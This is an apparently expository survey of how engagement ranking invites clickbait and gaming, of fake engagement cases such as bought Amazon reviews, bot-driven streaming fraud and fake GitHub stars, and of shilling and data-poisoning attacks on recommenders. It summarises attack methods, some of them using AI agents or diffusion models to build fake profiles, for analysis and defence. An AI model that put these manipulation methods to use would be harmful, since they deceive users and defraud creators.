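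The bigger problem is using likes to measure quality. Likes measure engagement, which gaming raises in the model whether or not the item is good. If anger attracts likes, the two would be positively correlated even if every tweet had the same quality. Anger is also a doubtful measure of gaming, since some authors are sincerely angry, and with good reason. Immorlica and colleagues found positive correlations for many other emotions too, including pleasant ones that wouldn't bother a reader. The simplest explanation may be that emotional tweets of all kinds get more likes. A better test would have readers rate quality separately and would measure something closer to a trick, such as how far a headline misrepresents its article.

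### What happens when gaming costs more

A platform might hope to improve its content by making gaming more expensive. Immorlica and colleagues prove that in the linear model this lowers the average quality of what users consume, for any number of creators, provided that users all have the same tolerance and α is high enough. The equilibrium formula gives these averages for two creators with t = 2 and α = 1:

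| Cost of gaming (γ) | Quality consumed | User's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 |

Competition determines how much creators spend in total. In this example, a creator's spending is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1, whatever gaming costs. If gaming is free, a creator who spends 0.44 can put all of it into quality and add as many tricks as the user will tolerate. If gaming costs γ = 0.1, the creator spends 0.24 on tricks and 0.2 on quality. If γ is 0.3, the creator spends all of it on tricks. Creators keep gaming at the higher price because it is still cheaper than quality and their rivals are still doing it.

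The last column of the table, the benefit to users, moves in the opposite direction from quality. When gaming takes no effort, users consume the most quality but get no benefit from it, because creators add tricks until staying is no better than leaving. As gaming gets harder, creators use fewer tricks, and users are better off even though the items are worse. Immorlica and colleagues present the quality result as a reason for platforms to publish their ranking formulas, which would make gaming easier. But if value means the benefit to the user, the example is a reason to make gaming harder.

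### Engagement ranking against two alternatives

Immorlica and colleagues compare ranking by engagement with ranking by quality and with recommending at random any item the user would accept. Ranking by quality is an ideal, because platforms can't observe q. Both alternatives leave creators with no reason to add tricks. With two creators, t = 2, α = 1 and γ = 0.1, the averages are:

| Method | Quality consumed | Engagement | User's utility |
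|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by engagement | 0.39 | 3.15 | 0.01 |
| Rank by quality | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Recommend at random | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Random recommendations give creators no reason to make an effort, so the user gets a basic item worth α = 1. Under engagement ranking, creators work on quality, but they also add tricks until almost all of the user's benefit is gone. Immorlica and colleagues prove that if all users have the same tolerance and α is positive, they are always worse off with engagement ranking than with random recommendations. If α is zero or negative, both methods leave users with nothing. With two levels of tolerance, either method can be better for users. In the watch-time version, the cases they found where engagement ranking was better required the two levels to be fairly close, and the cases where random recommendations were better required them to be far apart.

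The result is weaker evidence about real platforms than it might seem, because everyone in the model likes the same things. Real recommendations also have to match a cook with recipes and a chess player with chess, and a random choice from millions of posts would rarely suit anyone. The comparison isolates the harm from tricks and leaves out the main benefit of personalisation.

Engagement ranking produces far more engagement than the alternatives in the table. Immorlica and colleagues prove that it always produces at least as much as ranking by quality when all users have the same tolerance. When tolerance varies, it can produce less.

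For example, suppose that gaming is free, α = 1, half the users have almost no tolerance for it, and the other half have t = 0.5. An item with enough tricks to come first among the tolerant users would drive the rest away, so each creator has to choose which half to aim for. In equilibrium, each creator aims for each half equally often. Since a creator mostly competes for half the audience, high quality isn't worth producing. A quarter of the time, both creators aim for the tolerant half, and the other users find nothing they want. Average engagement is 0.41. If the platform ranks by quality instead, nobody uses tricks, every item is acceptable to everyone, and both creators compete for the whole audience, which raises average engagement to 0.67.

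The general proof covers two creators, gaming that takes no effort, and a large number of user groups with different tolerances for it, though numerical estimates by Immorlica and colleagues suggest that two groups are enough. The groups have to differ enough that creators can't realistically compete for several at once. Tolerance also has to be low overall, because tricks alone would draw plenty of engagement from very tolerant users. The result therefore holds only under some conditions, but it shows that a company interested only in engagement could do better by ranking on something other than engagement.

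An experiment that changes the ranking for a few users would miss all of these effects, because creators would keep making items for the old ranking. Ranking by engagement produces the most engagement on any fixed set of items, so the losses appear only after creators have adapted.

### Competition without clickbait

Other models of creator competition have more optimistic results. Acharya, Vangala and colleagues (2024), in *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems*, sort the models by what creators want. In exposure games, which Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz (2018) and Hron and colleagues (2022) studied, creators want as many people as possible to see their items. In engagement games, creators also gain more when those people engage more.

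Competition for exposure can leave some users with little to watch. *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a platform with many sports fans and a few travel enthusiasts, where every creator may end up making sports videos. It also reports that the recommendation rule Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz proposed can lead to an unlimited loss of user benefit, compared with the best set of items creators could have made.

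Yao and colleagues then show that the loss is limited if creators compete for engagement instead. They measure the loss with the price of anarchy, which is the greatest total benefit users could get divided by the total they get in the worst outcome of competition. In their model it is always below 2, so users get more than half of the best possible benefit. The bound is tighter when the platform shows more items and when users' choices are less predictable. With ten items and a noise level of 1 in users' choices, it is about 1.28, so users get at least 78% of the best possible benefit. The bound also holds for creators who learn by trial and error and never settle into an equilibrium.

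The apparent contradiction with Immorlica and colleagues arises because the models differ in what the platform measures. Yao and colleagues assume that the platform ranks items by how well they suit each user, and that creators' rewards are proportional to the benefit users get. Acharya and colleagues likewise treat engagement and benefit as the same quantity. In both of these models, a creator can gain only by giving users more of what they want. Competition therefore produces clickbait only when tricks can raise engagement without benefiting users, because creators who avoid those tricks then lose to competitors who use them.

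The platform's ranking matters more than whether it pays creators for exposure or for engagement. Acharya and colleagues classify the clickbait model as an engagement game, but creators in it receive a payoff of 1 for each recommendation, regardless of how much engagement follows. Creators use clickbait because the ranking rewards it, so paying them a fixed amount per view would not remove the incentive if the ranking stayed the same.

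Some models look at the variety and amount of content. Acharya and colleagues find that in equilibrium each creator concentrates on a single feature that appeals to users, and that different creators tend to choose different features. In simulations with data on films, music and clothing rental, creators specialised more and users benefited more when the platform added less randomness to its recommendations. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) finds an advantage in randomness. In its model, creators keep to one subject and decide how much to produce. If the platform sends almost every user to the best match, making more videos barely increases a creator's share of the traffic, so output falls. The two findings don't really conflict, since the first model fixes how much each creator makes and the second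 fixes the type of content.

Platforms can also choose how to reward creators, though most of these models treat the rewards as fixed. In *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026), a platform rewards creators with exposure. When it can't observe creators' ability, it concentrates attention on the more able ones, and whole categories of content may disappear. If it can also pay money, it pays the most able creators, for whom extra exposure is a relatively inefficient reward. It then makes fewer recommendations that viewers don't want.

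*CHASE* (2026) simulates adaptation over time instead of solving for an equilibrium. One language model ranked documents, another repeatedly rewrote them to rank higher, and a third rated their quality. Over 20 rounds in six subject areas, the features that raised a document's rank became less closely related to quality, even though the ranking model never changed. Control experiments showed that arbitrary rewriting didn't explain this. The size of the effect varied widely between subject areas, and since language models did both the ranking and the rating, some of it may reflect differences in how the two models evaluate text.

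### How creators respond to different rewards

All of this assumes that creators change what they make when the rewards change. *Incentivizing Engagement* (Balbuzanov, Gars and colleagues, 2025) tested this at a Kenyan news site where freelance writers chose their own topics. The site normally paid 100 shillings, a little under a dollar, per published article. From September 2017 to January 2018, 72 randomly chosen writers stayed on that contract, while 74 switched to one that paid by page views and paid nothing for articles with fewer than 400 views.

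| Outcome | Effect of paying per click |
|---|---|
| Daily page views per writer | +107% |
| Articles published | −74% |
| Preparation time, reported by writers | +25% |
| Share of articles about politics | +33 percentage points |
| Share of articles on national stories | +19 percentage points |
| Positive words in headlines | −17% |
| Editors' quality ratings | No significant change |

Writers spent more time preparing articles, but editors, who didn't know which contract a writer had, rated the articles no higher for accuracy, depth, impartiality or style. The extra effort apparently went into attracting readers. Toxic language also rose by 83%, though from a very low level. These results are good evidence that creators follow the rewards. They give less support to the prediction that quality rises with gaming, although the editors' ratings covered a shorter period than the other data and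 could have missed a small improvement.

It isn't clear how much of the change was gaming. Kenya held a disputed presidential election in August 2017 and a rerun that October, so readers may have had good reasons to want political news. Editors required headlines to match their articles, and the number of negative words in headlines didn't increase. The switch also affected the comparison group. Editors often rejected duplicate stories, so writers on the old contract may have left politics to those who had switched, which would exaggerate the difference between the groups.

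A model with one item per creator can't represent the fall in output. Writers who disliked risk cut back most, and average earnings under the new contract fell by 49%. Creators can also take their work elsewhere. ZEW's *Threat of Falling Revenues Drives YouTubers towards Patreon* reports that many creators turned to Patreon, where fans pay for subscriptions, after YouTube changed its advertising and moderation rules in 2017. Toxicity increased as audiences moved.

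In *The Attention-Information Trade-Off*, Serra-Garcia (2026) found that clickbait can mislead people without containing anything false. For the study, 149 freelancers summarised scientific research for the public. Some could earn a $5 bonus if a reader then answered questions about the research correctly. Others could earn it if a reader clicked to learn more, or if a reader thought the summary would be widely shared. Writers seeking clicks or shares included a smaller amount of accurate information, but no more false information. Their summaries were shorter and had more than twice as many exclamation and question marks.

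In the experiment, readers clicked on 25% of the summaries written for clicks and 20% of those written to inform, and the people who clicked learned more. But most people didn't click, and those who saw only the summaries written for clicks or shares scored 6 to 7 percentage points lower on questions about the research. Readers of the summaries written for clicks were also more likely to think that doctors officially recommended acting on the findings, which was usually wrong. The overall loss of knowledge was small. A ranking based on clicks would reflect only the benefit, because the people left with a wrong impression didn't click.

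Clickbait doesn't always attract more clicks, and creators don't always know whether it does. *The effects of an experimental attention economy on the production and consumption of news headlines* reports an experiment that paid competing headline writers for each click. The writers produced more headlines that left out information or didn't fit the story, but these got no more clicks. Readers clicked more on headlines they rated as informative. In Kenya, writers on the new contract became no better at predicting how many views their articles would get. In the clickbait model, by contrast, creators know exactly what users will engage with. Real competition may therefore lead writers to produce some clickbait only because they wrongly believe it gets more clicks.

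Most people who post don't respond much to engagement. *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) analysed an experiment with 4.9 million Twitter users in which the platform showed some users' tweets more often for two weeks. One extra like, reply or similar reaction led the average user to spend only about 8 more seconds on Twitter over the next two weeks. For the most responsive 1%, the increase was more than two minutes. Users who responded strongly also tended to have more followers, so a small group could have a large effect on what others see. However, the experiment measured how much people posted, not what they posted. The same is true of Srinivasan (2023), who found that people on Reddit and TikTok more than doubled their output for a month after a post went viral.

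Rewarding something other than engagement can have different effects. In May 2025 the Chinese platform Weibo began paying users 5 to 50 yuan for corrective notes on misleading posts. Only the first note on each post to pass the platform's review earned money. *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared the next 90 days with a forecast based on the previous 90. The number of notes rose sharply and their quality stayed about as expected, while engagement per note fell below the forecast. Paying only after review may have discouraged people from submitting poor notes in bulk. But the study had no comparison group and used a language model to rate the notes' quality, so its result is less certain than the Kenyan one.

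TechRepublic's *X Cuts Clickbait Payouts and Exposes a Creator Program Problem* argues that X's minimum requirements for payment had favoured people who could attract wide attention quickly and repeatedly, which encouraged clickbait. On 8 September 2026 X began replacing its revenue-sharing programme with rewards for original content, according to Tubefilter's *X replaces revenue sharing model with new program centered around original content* (2026). X counts meaningful transformations of other people's posts as original, so creators now have a reason to find out how little they can change a post and still get paid.

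## Fake engagement and fake accounts

The creators in these models and experiments had to make something people would react to, but others buy or manufacture the reactions. Fake engagement is any signal that someone produces to move a ranking rather than out of interest in the item. It can come from bots (programs that operate accounts automatically), paid people, or groups following a shared plan.

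Sybil accounts, which one party controls but presents as separate people, needn't be bots, since one person can run several by hand. Coordinated activity is a broader term for accounts acting on a shared plan, whether one person or a thousand people stand behind them. These invented examples show how the terms apply:

| Example | Who is behind the accounts | Fake engagement? |
|---|---|---|
| A program plays one musician's songs all day on 1,000 accounts | One operator | Yes |
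| Shoppers get refunds for posting five-star reviews | A different person for each account | Yes |
| A scammer likes posts from hacked accounts | One operator | Yes |
| Fans agree to listen to a new single on release day | A different person for each account | Mostly no |
| The same fans leave the single playing on mute overnight | A different person for each account | Yes |

A useful test for fan activity is whether fans would have done the same thing if the platform didn't count it. Fans who agree to stream a single on a particular day would have listened to it anyway, and the agreement changes only the timing. Playing a song on mute fails the test because it serves only to raise the play count. Many real campaigns include both kinds of play. Li, Shao and Lyu (2026) point out in *CoSimRec* that civic campaigns and emergency responses also involve many accounts acting at once, so a detector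 that looks for coordination can flag legitimate activity.

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) distinguishes fake reviews from "incentivized" ones. Both kinds of reviewer get a free or cheaper product, but the buyer of a fake review pays only if it is positive, while an incentivized reviewer can write anything and normally discloses the gift.

### How fake profiles move a recommender

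Many recommenders infer a person's taste from people with similar histories, a method called collaborative filtering. In a simple version, the system predicts a user's rating of an item by averaging other users' ratings, with more weight on similar users:

r̂ = Σ_v s_v r_v / Σ_v s_v

Here r_v is user v's rating of the item and s_v is how similar v's past ratings are to those of the person receiving the recommendation. If two real users, with similarities of 0.8 and 0.7, both rate a film 2 out of 5, the prediction is 2. Adding three fake profiles that each have a similarity of 0.6 and rate the film 5 raises the prediction to (0.8 × 2 + 0.7 × 2 + 3 × 0.6 × 5) / (0.8 + 0.7 + 1.8), or about 3.6.

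A fake profile influences a person's recommendations only if its ratings resemble that person's. A profile that rated only the promoted film would have no ratings in common with that person and would get zero weight, so fake profiles also rate other items. *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) tested two early attacks of this kind on film ratings. The random attack gives these filler items ratings scattered around the overall average, while the average attack uses each item's own average, which takes more knowledge of the system. Lam and Riedl found that the damage depended on the algorithm and on the item being promoted. Later researchers added the bandwagon attack, which gives high ratings to a few very popular items so that the fake profile resembles the many real users who like them too.

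Researchers now usually call such attacks shilling or data poisoning, because the fake profiles enter the data from which the system learns. *SemanticShield* (2025) gives a formal definition. Let R be the table of which users interacted with which items. The platform trains a model by choosing the parameters θ that minimise its prediction error on R. An attacker adds fake interactions R_M, so the platform unknowingly solves

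θ* = arg min L_rec(f_θ(R ∪ R_M))

where L_rec is the error and f_θ is the model. The attacker chooses R_M so that the model with parameters θ* ranks the target items as high as possible. This is hard to do exactly, because every possible set of fake profiles leads to a different trained model.

Recent attacks use generative AI to design the fake profiles. In *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion*, Qiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model, the type of system behind many image generators. On three datasets and five recommenders, its profiles promoted their targets more strongly than earlier attacks and were harder to detect. In Vo and Nguyen's *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026), one AI agent directs a group of others, which switch roles and adapt to different kinds of recommender. With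 the same number of fake profiles, this attack outperformed strong earlier ones and did less damage to other recommendations. These results show what attackers could do but are little evidence of how often they do it. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) notes that researchers have carried out experimental attacks on YouTube, Google Search, Amazon and Yelp, and that Amazon, Sony and eBay have reported real attacks.

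### Whether the promoted item reaches anyone

A fake profile can raise an item's rank without anyone seeing the item. Li and colleagues therefore measured exposure, the share of real users' recommendation slots that went to promoted items. Their simulation had 200 users and 1,000 items, 40 of them promoted. It ran for 30 rounds of behaviour, and the recommender updated after each one. They ran each case with and without the coordinated accounts and took the difference in exposure. The table gives this increase, in percentage points, for the more intensive of two campaigns.

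| Data | Random order | Ranked by popularity | Ranked by several signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.0 | 2.6 | 8.4 |
| Films | 0.0 | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| Music | 0.0 | 47.0 | 39.4 |

The last column combines popularity with the user's interests, similar users' behaviour, freshness and quality. Adding these signals reduced exposure for music but increased it for news and films, so a more elaborate formula isn't necessarily safer. The random order gave the coordinated accounts nothing to influence. The 47 points for music came from a small simulated world, and the effect shrank when Li and colleagues added real users without adding more fake activity. They did not calibrate their simulated users to how people behave, though user behaviour affects exposure less than it affects clicks.

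They also attacked LightGCN, a recommender that learns from the network of links between users and items. In a small film dataset, bandwagon profiles promoted one obscure film:

| Fake profiles injected | Places gained by the film | Success in reaching top-20 lists | Real preferences recovered in top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 7.0% |
| 5% | 1,253 | 0% | 7.4% |
| 10% | 1,375 | 5% | 7.1% |
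| 20% | 1,418 | 97% | 7.0% |

The first 5% of fakes lifted the film more than a thousand places, but still to a position where nobody would see it. The last step lifted it only 43 places but put it in front of almost everyone. The final column, a standard measure of accuracy, barely changed, so a platform that monitored only average accuracy would have missed the attack.

In a larger test with nine films and repeated retraining, exposure stayed near zero until the fake profiles reached 20%, and at 25% it rose by about 3.5 percentage points. Fake profiles without filler items had almost no effect at any percentage. Li and colleagues warn against treating 25% as a general threshold. If the same proportion applied to a service with 100 million users, an attack would take about 25 million fake accounts. A small community or a new item with few ratings is probably a more realistic target.

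### Why copied accounts can match any score

One defence would be to weight each signal by the reputation of the account behind it. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, showed that a large class of reputation functions can't withstand sybil accounts. Their model is a network in which an arrow from one account to another records an endorsement, such as a follow or a good rating. A reputation function computes each account's score from the whole network. The attacker can create any number of accounts and draw any arrows among them.

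A reputation function is sybilproof if an attacker can't gain by creating fake accounts. Cheng and Friedman define this in two ways. The value version requires that no fake account score higher than the attacker did before the attack. The rank version requires that no fake account overtake an account that was ahead of the attacker. They proved that no symmetric reputation function is sybilproof, apart from trivial ones such as one that gives everyone the same score.

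A function is symmetric if scores depend only on the pattern of arrows and not on which account is which, so two accounts that swap places in the network also swap scores. This seems fair. Counting followers is symmetric, and so are more sophisticated rules that give an endorsement more weight when the endorser is well endorsed.

In a small example of this weakness, accounts B, C and D endorse A, and nobody endorses E. The owner of E creates four accounts, A′, B′, C′ and D′, and has the last three endorse A′. The network now contains two identical clusters. Any symmetric rule must give A′ the same score as A, because swapping the clusters leaves the pattern of endorsements unchanged. Discounting endorsements from obscure accounts doesn't help, since B′, C′ and D′ are exactly as obscure as B, C and D. Under a simple count, one more fake endorser would put A′ ahead of A and give E's owner the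 top account.

A rule can escape this result only if it treats some accounts differently from the start. It might begin from accounts the platform has verified, or from the person viewing the feed, and follow endorsements outward. Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which rules based on paths and flows are sybilproof. Maximum flow, for example, treats each endorsement as a pipe with a limited capacity and scores an account by how much could flow to it from the trusted starting point. If real people's endorsements of the attacker have a total capacity of 2, no fake account behind the attacker can score more than 2, however many endorsements the fakes give one another.

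This protects the top of the ranking better than it protects a total. A thousand fake accounts could each score 2, for a total of 2,000. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses a stricter standard that adds up the benefit to all of the attacker's accounts, and maximum flow fails it. Adding up is the right test when every account can vote or leave a like. A rule could instead make all accounts share the same flow, so that the thousand fakes together counted for no more than 2.

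The drawback is that a genuine newcomer, such as a musician whom no trusted account has endorsed, would score zero, just like a sybil account. The theorem also assumes that accounts are free to create, so it matters less where each one requires real money or effort.

Collaborative filtering starts from one user's history, so it isn't fully symmetric. But an attacker can make fake accounts appear to share that user's tastes without anyone's help, by copying popular ratings. Endorsements from real people are harder to get, although people do endorse strangers and sell endorsements.

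### Bought reviews on Amazon

He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio observed such a market directly. Amazon sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups, offering to refund buyers after they posted a five-star review. For about 15% of products, sellers also offered a commission, which averaged $6.24. From October 2019 to June 2020, research assistants joined the groups, identified roughly 1,500 of the products and recorded when each seller started and stopped recruiting. The researchers later counted about 23 active groups on an average day, with around 16,000 members each, although members often belonged to several groups.

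This gave them a list of products whose sellers were buying reviews, compiled without relying on Amazon's detection. Studies of fake engagement usually lack such a list. The reviewers had actually bought the products, so Amazon marked their reviews as verified purchases. Amazon eventually deleted about half of all reviews for these products, but on average more than 100 days after they appeared, while the median campaign to recruit reviewers lasted six days.

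He and colleagues also worked out when a fake review pays for itself. The seller loses the cost of making the product, plus sales tax, payment fees and Amazon's commission. If each further sale brings in a profit, the number of extra sales needed to break even is

Q = (1 − λ + τ + F + c) / (λ − c)

where λ is the seller's margin as a share of the price, τ is the sales tax (6.56%), F is the payment fee (2.9%) and c is Amazon's commission (8% in some categories). Their example compares two products that both sell for $25:

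| Production cost | Margin (λ) | Cost of one fake review | Profit per extra sale | Extra sales needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 40% | $19.37 | $8 | 2.4 |
| $20 | 20% | $24.37 | $3 | 8.1 |

If the cheaper product is also the worse one, its seller has more to gain from fake reviews. This is the same problem as in the clickbait model, where tricks are an easier way to compete than quality. The calculation leaves out the risk of punishment and the possibility that a bad product sells less even with good reviews.

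In the first weeks of a fake-review campaign, new reviews per week nearly doubled and the average new rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars. Sales rose from about 16 to 20 units a week. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio's *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews* reports that products also moved up substantially in Amazon's search results and stayed there for several weeks, although the rise in ratings began to fade after two weeks. The higher search position may have brought in further sales.

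Sellers often cut prices and bought more advertising while they were recruiting fake reviewers, so the reviews may not have caused all of the improvement in sales rank. To separate the effects, He and colleagues used a purge in mid-March 2020, when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. Sellers who began recruiting just before or during the purge gained little from the reviews, while those who recruited at other times got the usual boost. Comparing the two groups, the researchers estimate that fake reviews improved a product's sales rank by about 16%. The purge coincided with the start of the pandemic in the United States, when shopping was changing quickly. Their method adjusts for weekly shocks that affected all products alike, but not for every shock that affected some products more than others.

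The gains didn't last after sellers stopped buying fake reviews. Sales fell significantly, and over eight weeks the average new rating dropped from 4.4 to 4.1 as the share of one-star reviews grew. He and colleagues conclude that the buyers were mainly sellers of low-quality products. This counts against an argument in economics that fake reviews might work like advertising. In that argument, good sellers might buy the most reviews because they have the most to gain from being discovered, which would help shoppers find good products.

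Ratings were bound to fall somewhat once the fake five-star reviews stopped. But the rating ended up below its pre-campaign level of 4.3, and complaints in the one-star reviews focused more on product quality. This supports the conclusion, though it doesn't rule out that buyers were disappointed by an ordinary product after reading inflated praise. Only 94 of the 1,500 products were less than a month old, which means few were new products seeking their first customers.

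### Fake streams and fake stars

Music services pay royalties from a shared pool, largely according to how often people play each song, so fake plays can make money even if no song becomes popular. According to *Music Streaming Fraudster Gets 18 Months in Prison* (Cowen, 2026), Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, did this from 2017 to 2024. *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* (Compton, 2026) reports that he used as many as 10,000 bot accounts at a time. The accounts played hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs billions of times. Smith needed so many songs because platforms would have noticed an abnormal number of plays for any one of them (The Washington Times, 2026).

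If 2 billion plays were spread evenly over 200,000 songs, each song would have only 10,000, too few to make it a hit. Smith's fraud mainly exploited the payment formula. The plays could also have affected rankings, since services use listening records to decide what to recommend, but the coverage of the case is about money, not rankings.

Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026), which links to a Justice Department document, reports that a distributor flagged Smith's streams as abuse in March 2018 and threatened that October to withdraw the music. Smith called the warning "absolutely wrong and crazy". The payments continued for six years and reached $8,091,843.64. Because royalties come from a shared pool, that money would otherwise have gone to other musicians and songwriters.

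Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud on 19 March 2026 and agreed to forfeit more than $8 million (Music Business Worldwide, *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*). On 6 October a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors had wanted closer to four years, according to Cooke's *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (2026).

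Deezer, a French streaming service, reported in January 2026 that up to 85% of the plays of fully AI-generated songs on its service in 2025 were fraudulent. That figure comes from the company's own detector and covers a type of song that few people listen to, so it doesn't show the rate of fraud across music streaming as a whole.

On GitHub, where programmers share code, users can give a project a star. Developers often treat the number of stars as a sign that software is popular and trustworthy. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub*, by Hao He, Haoqin Yang and colleagues, searched activity from 2019 to 2024 for accounts that did little besides give stars and for groups of accounts that starred the same projects at about the same time. Suspected fake stars surged in 2024. Most promoted short-lived projects containing phishing or malware, and many of the others promoted AI and blockchain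 software.

Like fake Amazon reviews, fake stars had only a brief benefit, helping to attract real stars for less than two months before becoming a liability. The researchers inferred which stars were fake from behaviour, whereas those who studied Amazon watched sellers recruit reviewers. Inferring from behaviour could miss fake stars from accounts with ordinary histories and flag some real users who do little on the site besides give stars.

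### A scam network on Threads

Engadget's *Threads' ubiquitous Mr Beast spam is part of a massive crypto scam*, published in July 2026, describes coordinated accounts on Meta's social network Threads. The accounts reply to popular posts with a nonsensical phrase and a blurry picture of a made-up news story about the YouTuber Mr Beast giving away money through a website. The sites are fake casinos that try to get visitors to deposit money or hand over their card details. Zach Edwards, a researcher at the security company Infoblox, linked the posts to a person or group running more than 10,000 such sites.

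Engadget found dozens of these accounts, a handful of which had close to a million views in the previous 30 days. Some seemed to be ordinary users' hacked accounts, and others were fairly new and did little except promote the casinos. An account with a long, genuine history can still produce fake engagement if it is hacked. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported a similar mix of hacked and purchased accounts behind betting-site spam on the chat platform Discord, and Edwards found that some of the websites in the Threads spam also appeared in a wave of Discord spam that year.

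The format fits what Threads appears to reward, since Meta has said that half of all views on Threads come from replies. Engadget suggests that people also spend longer on the posts because the words are puzzling and the picture is hard to read, and that the ranking system may count this as interest. Edwards believes that the network tries out variations to see which get the most views and which get past Meta's detection. This is plausible, but nobody outside Meta can check how much the ranking helped, and a reply under a popular post gets some views just by being there.

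Views also didn't necessarily lead to victims, since many of the casino sites had very little traffic. The posts had been appearing for over a year, and users joked that a post had "made it" once the Mr Beast replies arrived. Meta removed some of the accounts during that time. Mark Beare of the security company Malwarebytes thinks Meta has good enough detection tools but hasn't made the problem a priority. Meta hadn't commented when Engadget published the article.

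### What removal counts leave out

Platforms often report how many fake accounts they have removed, but that number depends on both how many fakes there are and what share of them the platform finds. A platform that removes 1 million fake accounts may have found 90% of about 1.1 million and left about 110,000 in place, or found 10% of 10 million and left 9 million.

A change in the number of removals is just as ambiguous. Removals can rise because there are more fakes, because detection has improved, because the platform has started to count differently, or because the same people keep coming back. He et al. saw Facebook delete groups for buying reviews, only for the groups to reappear quickly. If an operator has 1,000 accounts and replaces them each week as they are removed, a platform could remove 52,000 in a year and still have about 1,000 active at any time.

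Estimating how many fakes remain requires evidence from outside the detection system. A platform can have people carefully check a random sample of accounts, though the best fakes may fool them too. Researchers can also compile a list of known fakes independently and see how many the platform removes. He and colleagues did this with products and found that Amazon deleted about half of those products' reviews. That share is more informative than a total number of removals, although some of the deleted reviews may have been genuine.

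A third approach compares the results of two detectors. Suppose one finds 600 fake accounts, another finds 500, and 100 are on both lists. The second detector found 100 of the first one's 600, or a sixth. If it finds a sixth of all fakes, there must be about 3,000, of which the two have found only 1,000. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. It assumes that being on one list doesn't change an account's chance of being on the other. In practice both detectors will probably find the obvious fakes and miss the well-disguised ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

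## How a ranking learns from behaviour it caused

Deleting a fake account doesn't always undo its effects. If its plays pushed a song up a chart, real people heard the song as a result, and the ranking can keep learning from their plays after the account is gone. This is an example of a feedback loop, in which a ranking influences people's behaviour by determining what they see, and is then retrained on that behaviour.

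*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes users, creators and the recommender as three linked systems that keep responding to one another. Users can react only to items they are shown, so a missing click may mean that a user wasn't interested or that the item was never shown. A ranking that treats both as lack of interest will keep unseen items hidden.

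This loop can occur without an adversary. An item that happens to get early attention rises in the ranking, its new position brings more reactions, and those reactions keep it there. An adversary can start this process for a chosen item, or steer it later by adding reactions. As De Pasquale and colleagues point out, the rewards for early engagement help explain why people buy clicks from click farms, which supply them using bots or paid people.

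### Two items and one slot

In an invented example, two new items, X and Y, compete for a slot that gets 1,000 views a day. Real viewers click on X 2% of the time and on Y 3% of the time, so Y should have the slot. Before the first day, X's owner arranges 50 fake views with a click on each.

If the platform ranks by total clicks, X's 50 fake clicks put it ahead of Y, which has none, and X takes the slot. X then gains about 20 real clicks a day, while Y gains none because nobody sees it. After a year X leads by about 7,350 to 0. Even if the platform finds and deletes the fake clicks after the first day, X keeps the slot because it still leads by about 20 to 0.

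The fake clicks won X the slot, but X kept it permanently because of the ranking rule. X would have kept the slot just as long if both items had started at zero and the platform had picked X by tossing a coin.

If the platform ranks by click rate and already knows that Y's rate is 3%, X loses the slot after five days:

| End of day | X's clicks | X's views | X's measured click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
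| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 1 | 70 | 1,050 | 6.67% |
| 2 | 90 | 2,050 | 4.39% |
| 3 | 110 | 3,050 | 3.61% |
| 4 | 130 | 4,050 | 3.21% |
| 5 | 150 | 5,050 | 2.97% |

Real views dilute the fake ones until X's rate drops below 3%. The platform loses about 50 real clicks in total, 10 for each day that X holds the slot. To keep the slot longer, X's owner has to add roughly ten fake clicks for each extra day. Music charts and "most popular" lists rank more or less by totals, while a feed like X's, which predicts the probability of each reaction, is closer to ranking by rate.

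The correction works only because the platform knows Y's rate. Suppose its estimate rests on 100 early views with 3 clicks, and X's owner then sends Y 100 fake views with no clicks. Y's measured rate falls to 1.5%. X can now hold the slot with its true rate of 2%, without any fake clicks, and Y gets no more views that could correct the estimate.

*Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users* (Golrezaei, Manshadi and colleagues, 2020) proves that the same weakness affects a standard method designed to keep exploring. The method ranks each product by the highest click rate that is still plausible given the data, which gives products with few views the benefit of the doubt. The proof uses an example with two products, in which real customers look only at the top one. They always click on it if it is the better product, and half the time if it is the worse one.

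The fake users begin by clicking on nothing, which makes both products look bad. They then click on the worse product whenever it is on top, and leave. After that, real customers see the worse product and click on it more often than its record would predict, so its estimate rises and the method keeps showing it instead of trying the other one. The lasting damage comes from making the better product look bad. Fake clicks on the worse product alone wouldn't have been enough, because the method would have kept showing it and soon corrected the overestimate.

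The number of fake users in this attack grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of visitors. For a million visitors, it is about 760, fewer than one in a thousand. The theorem concerns very large numbers of visitors, so this figure is only a rough guide, and many real shoppers look past the first result. But Golrezaei and colleagues also found the weakness in simulations of more realistic settings.

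### Popularity without cheating

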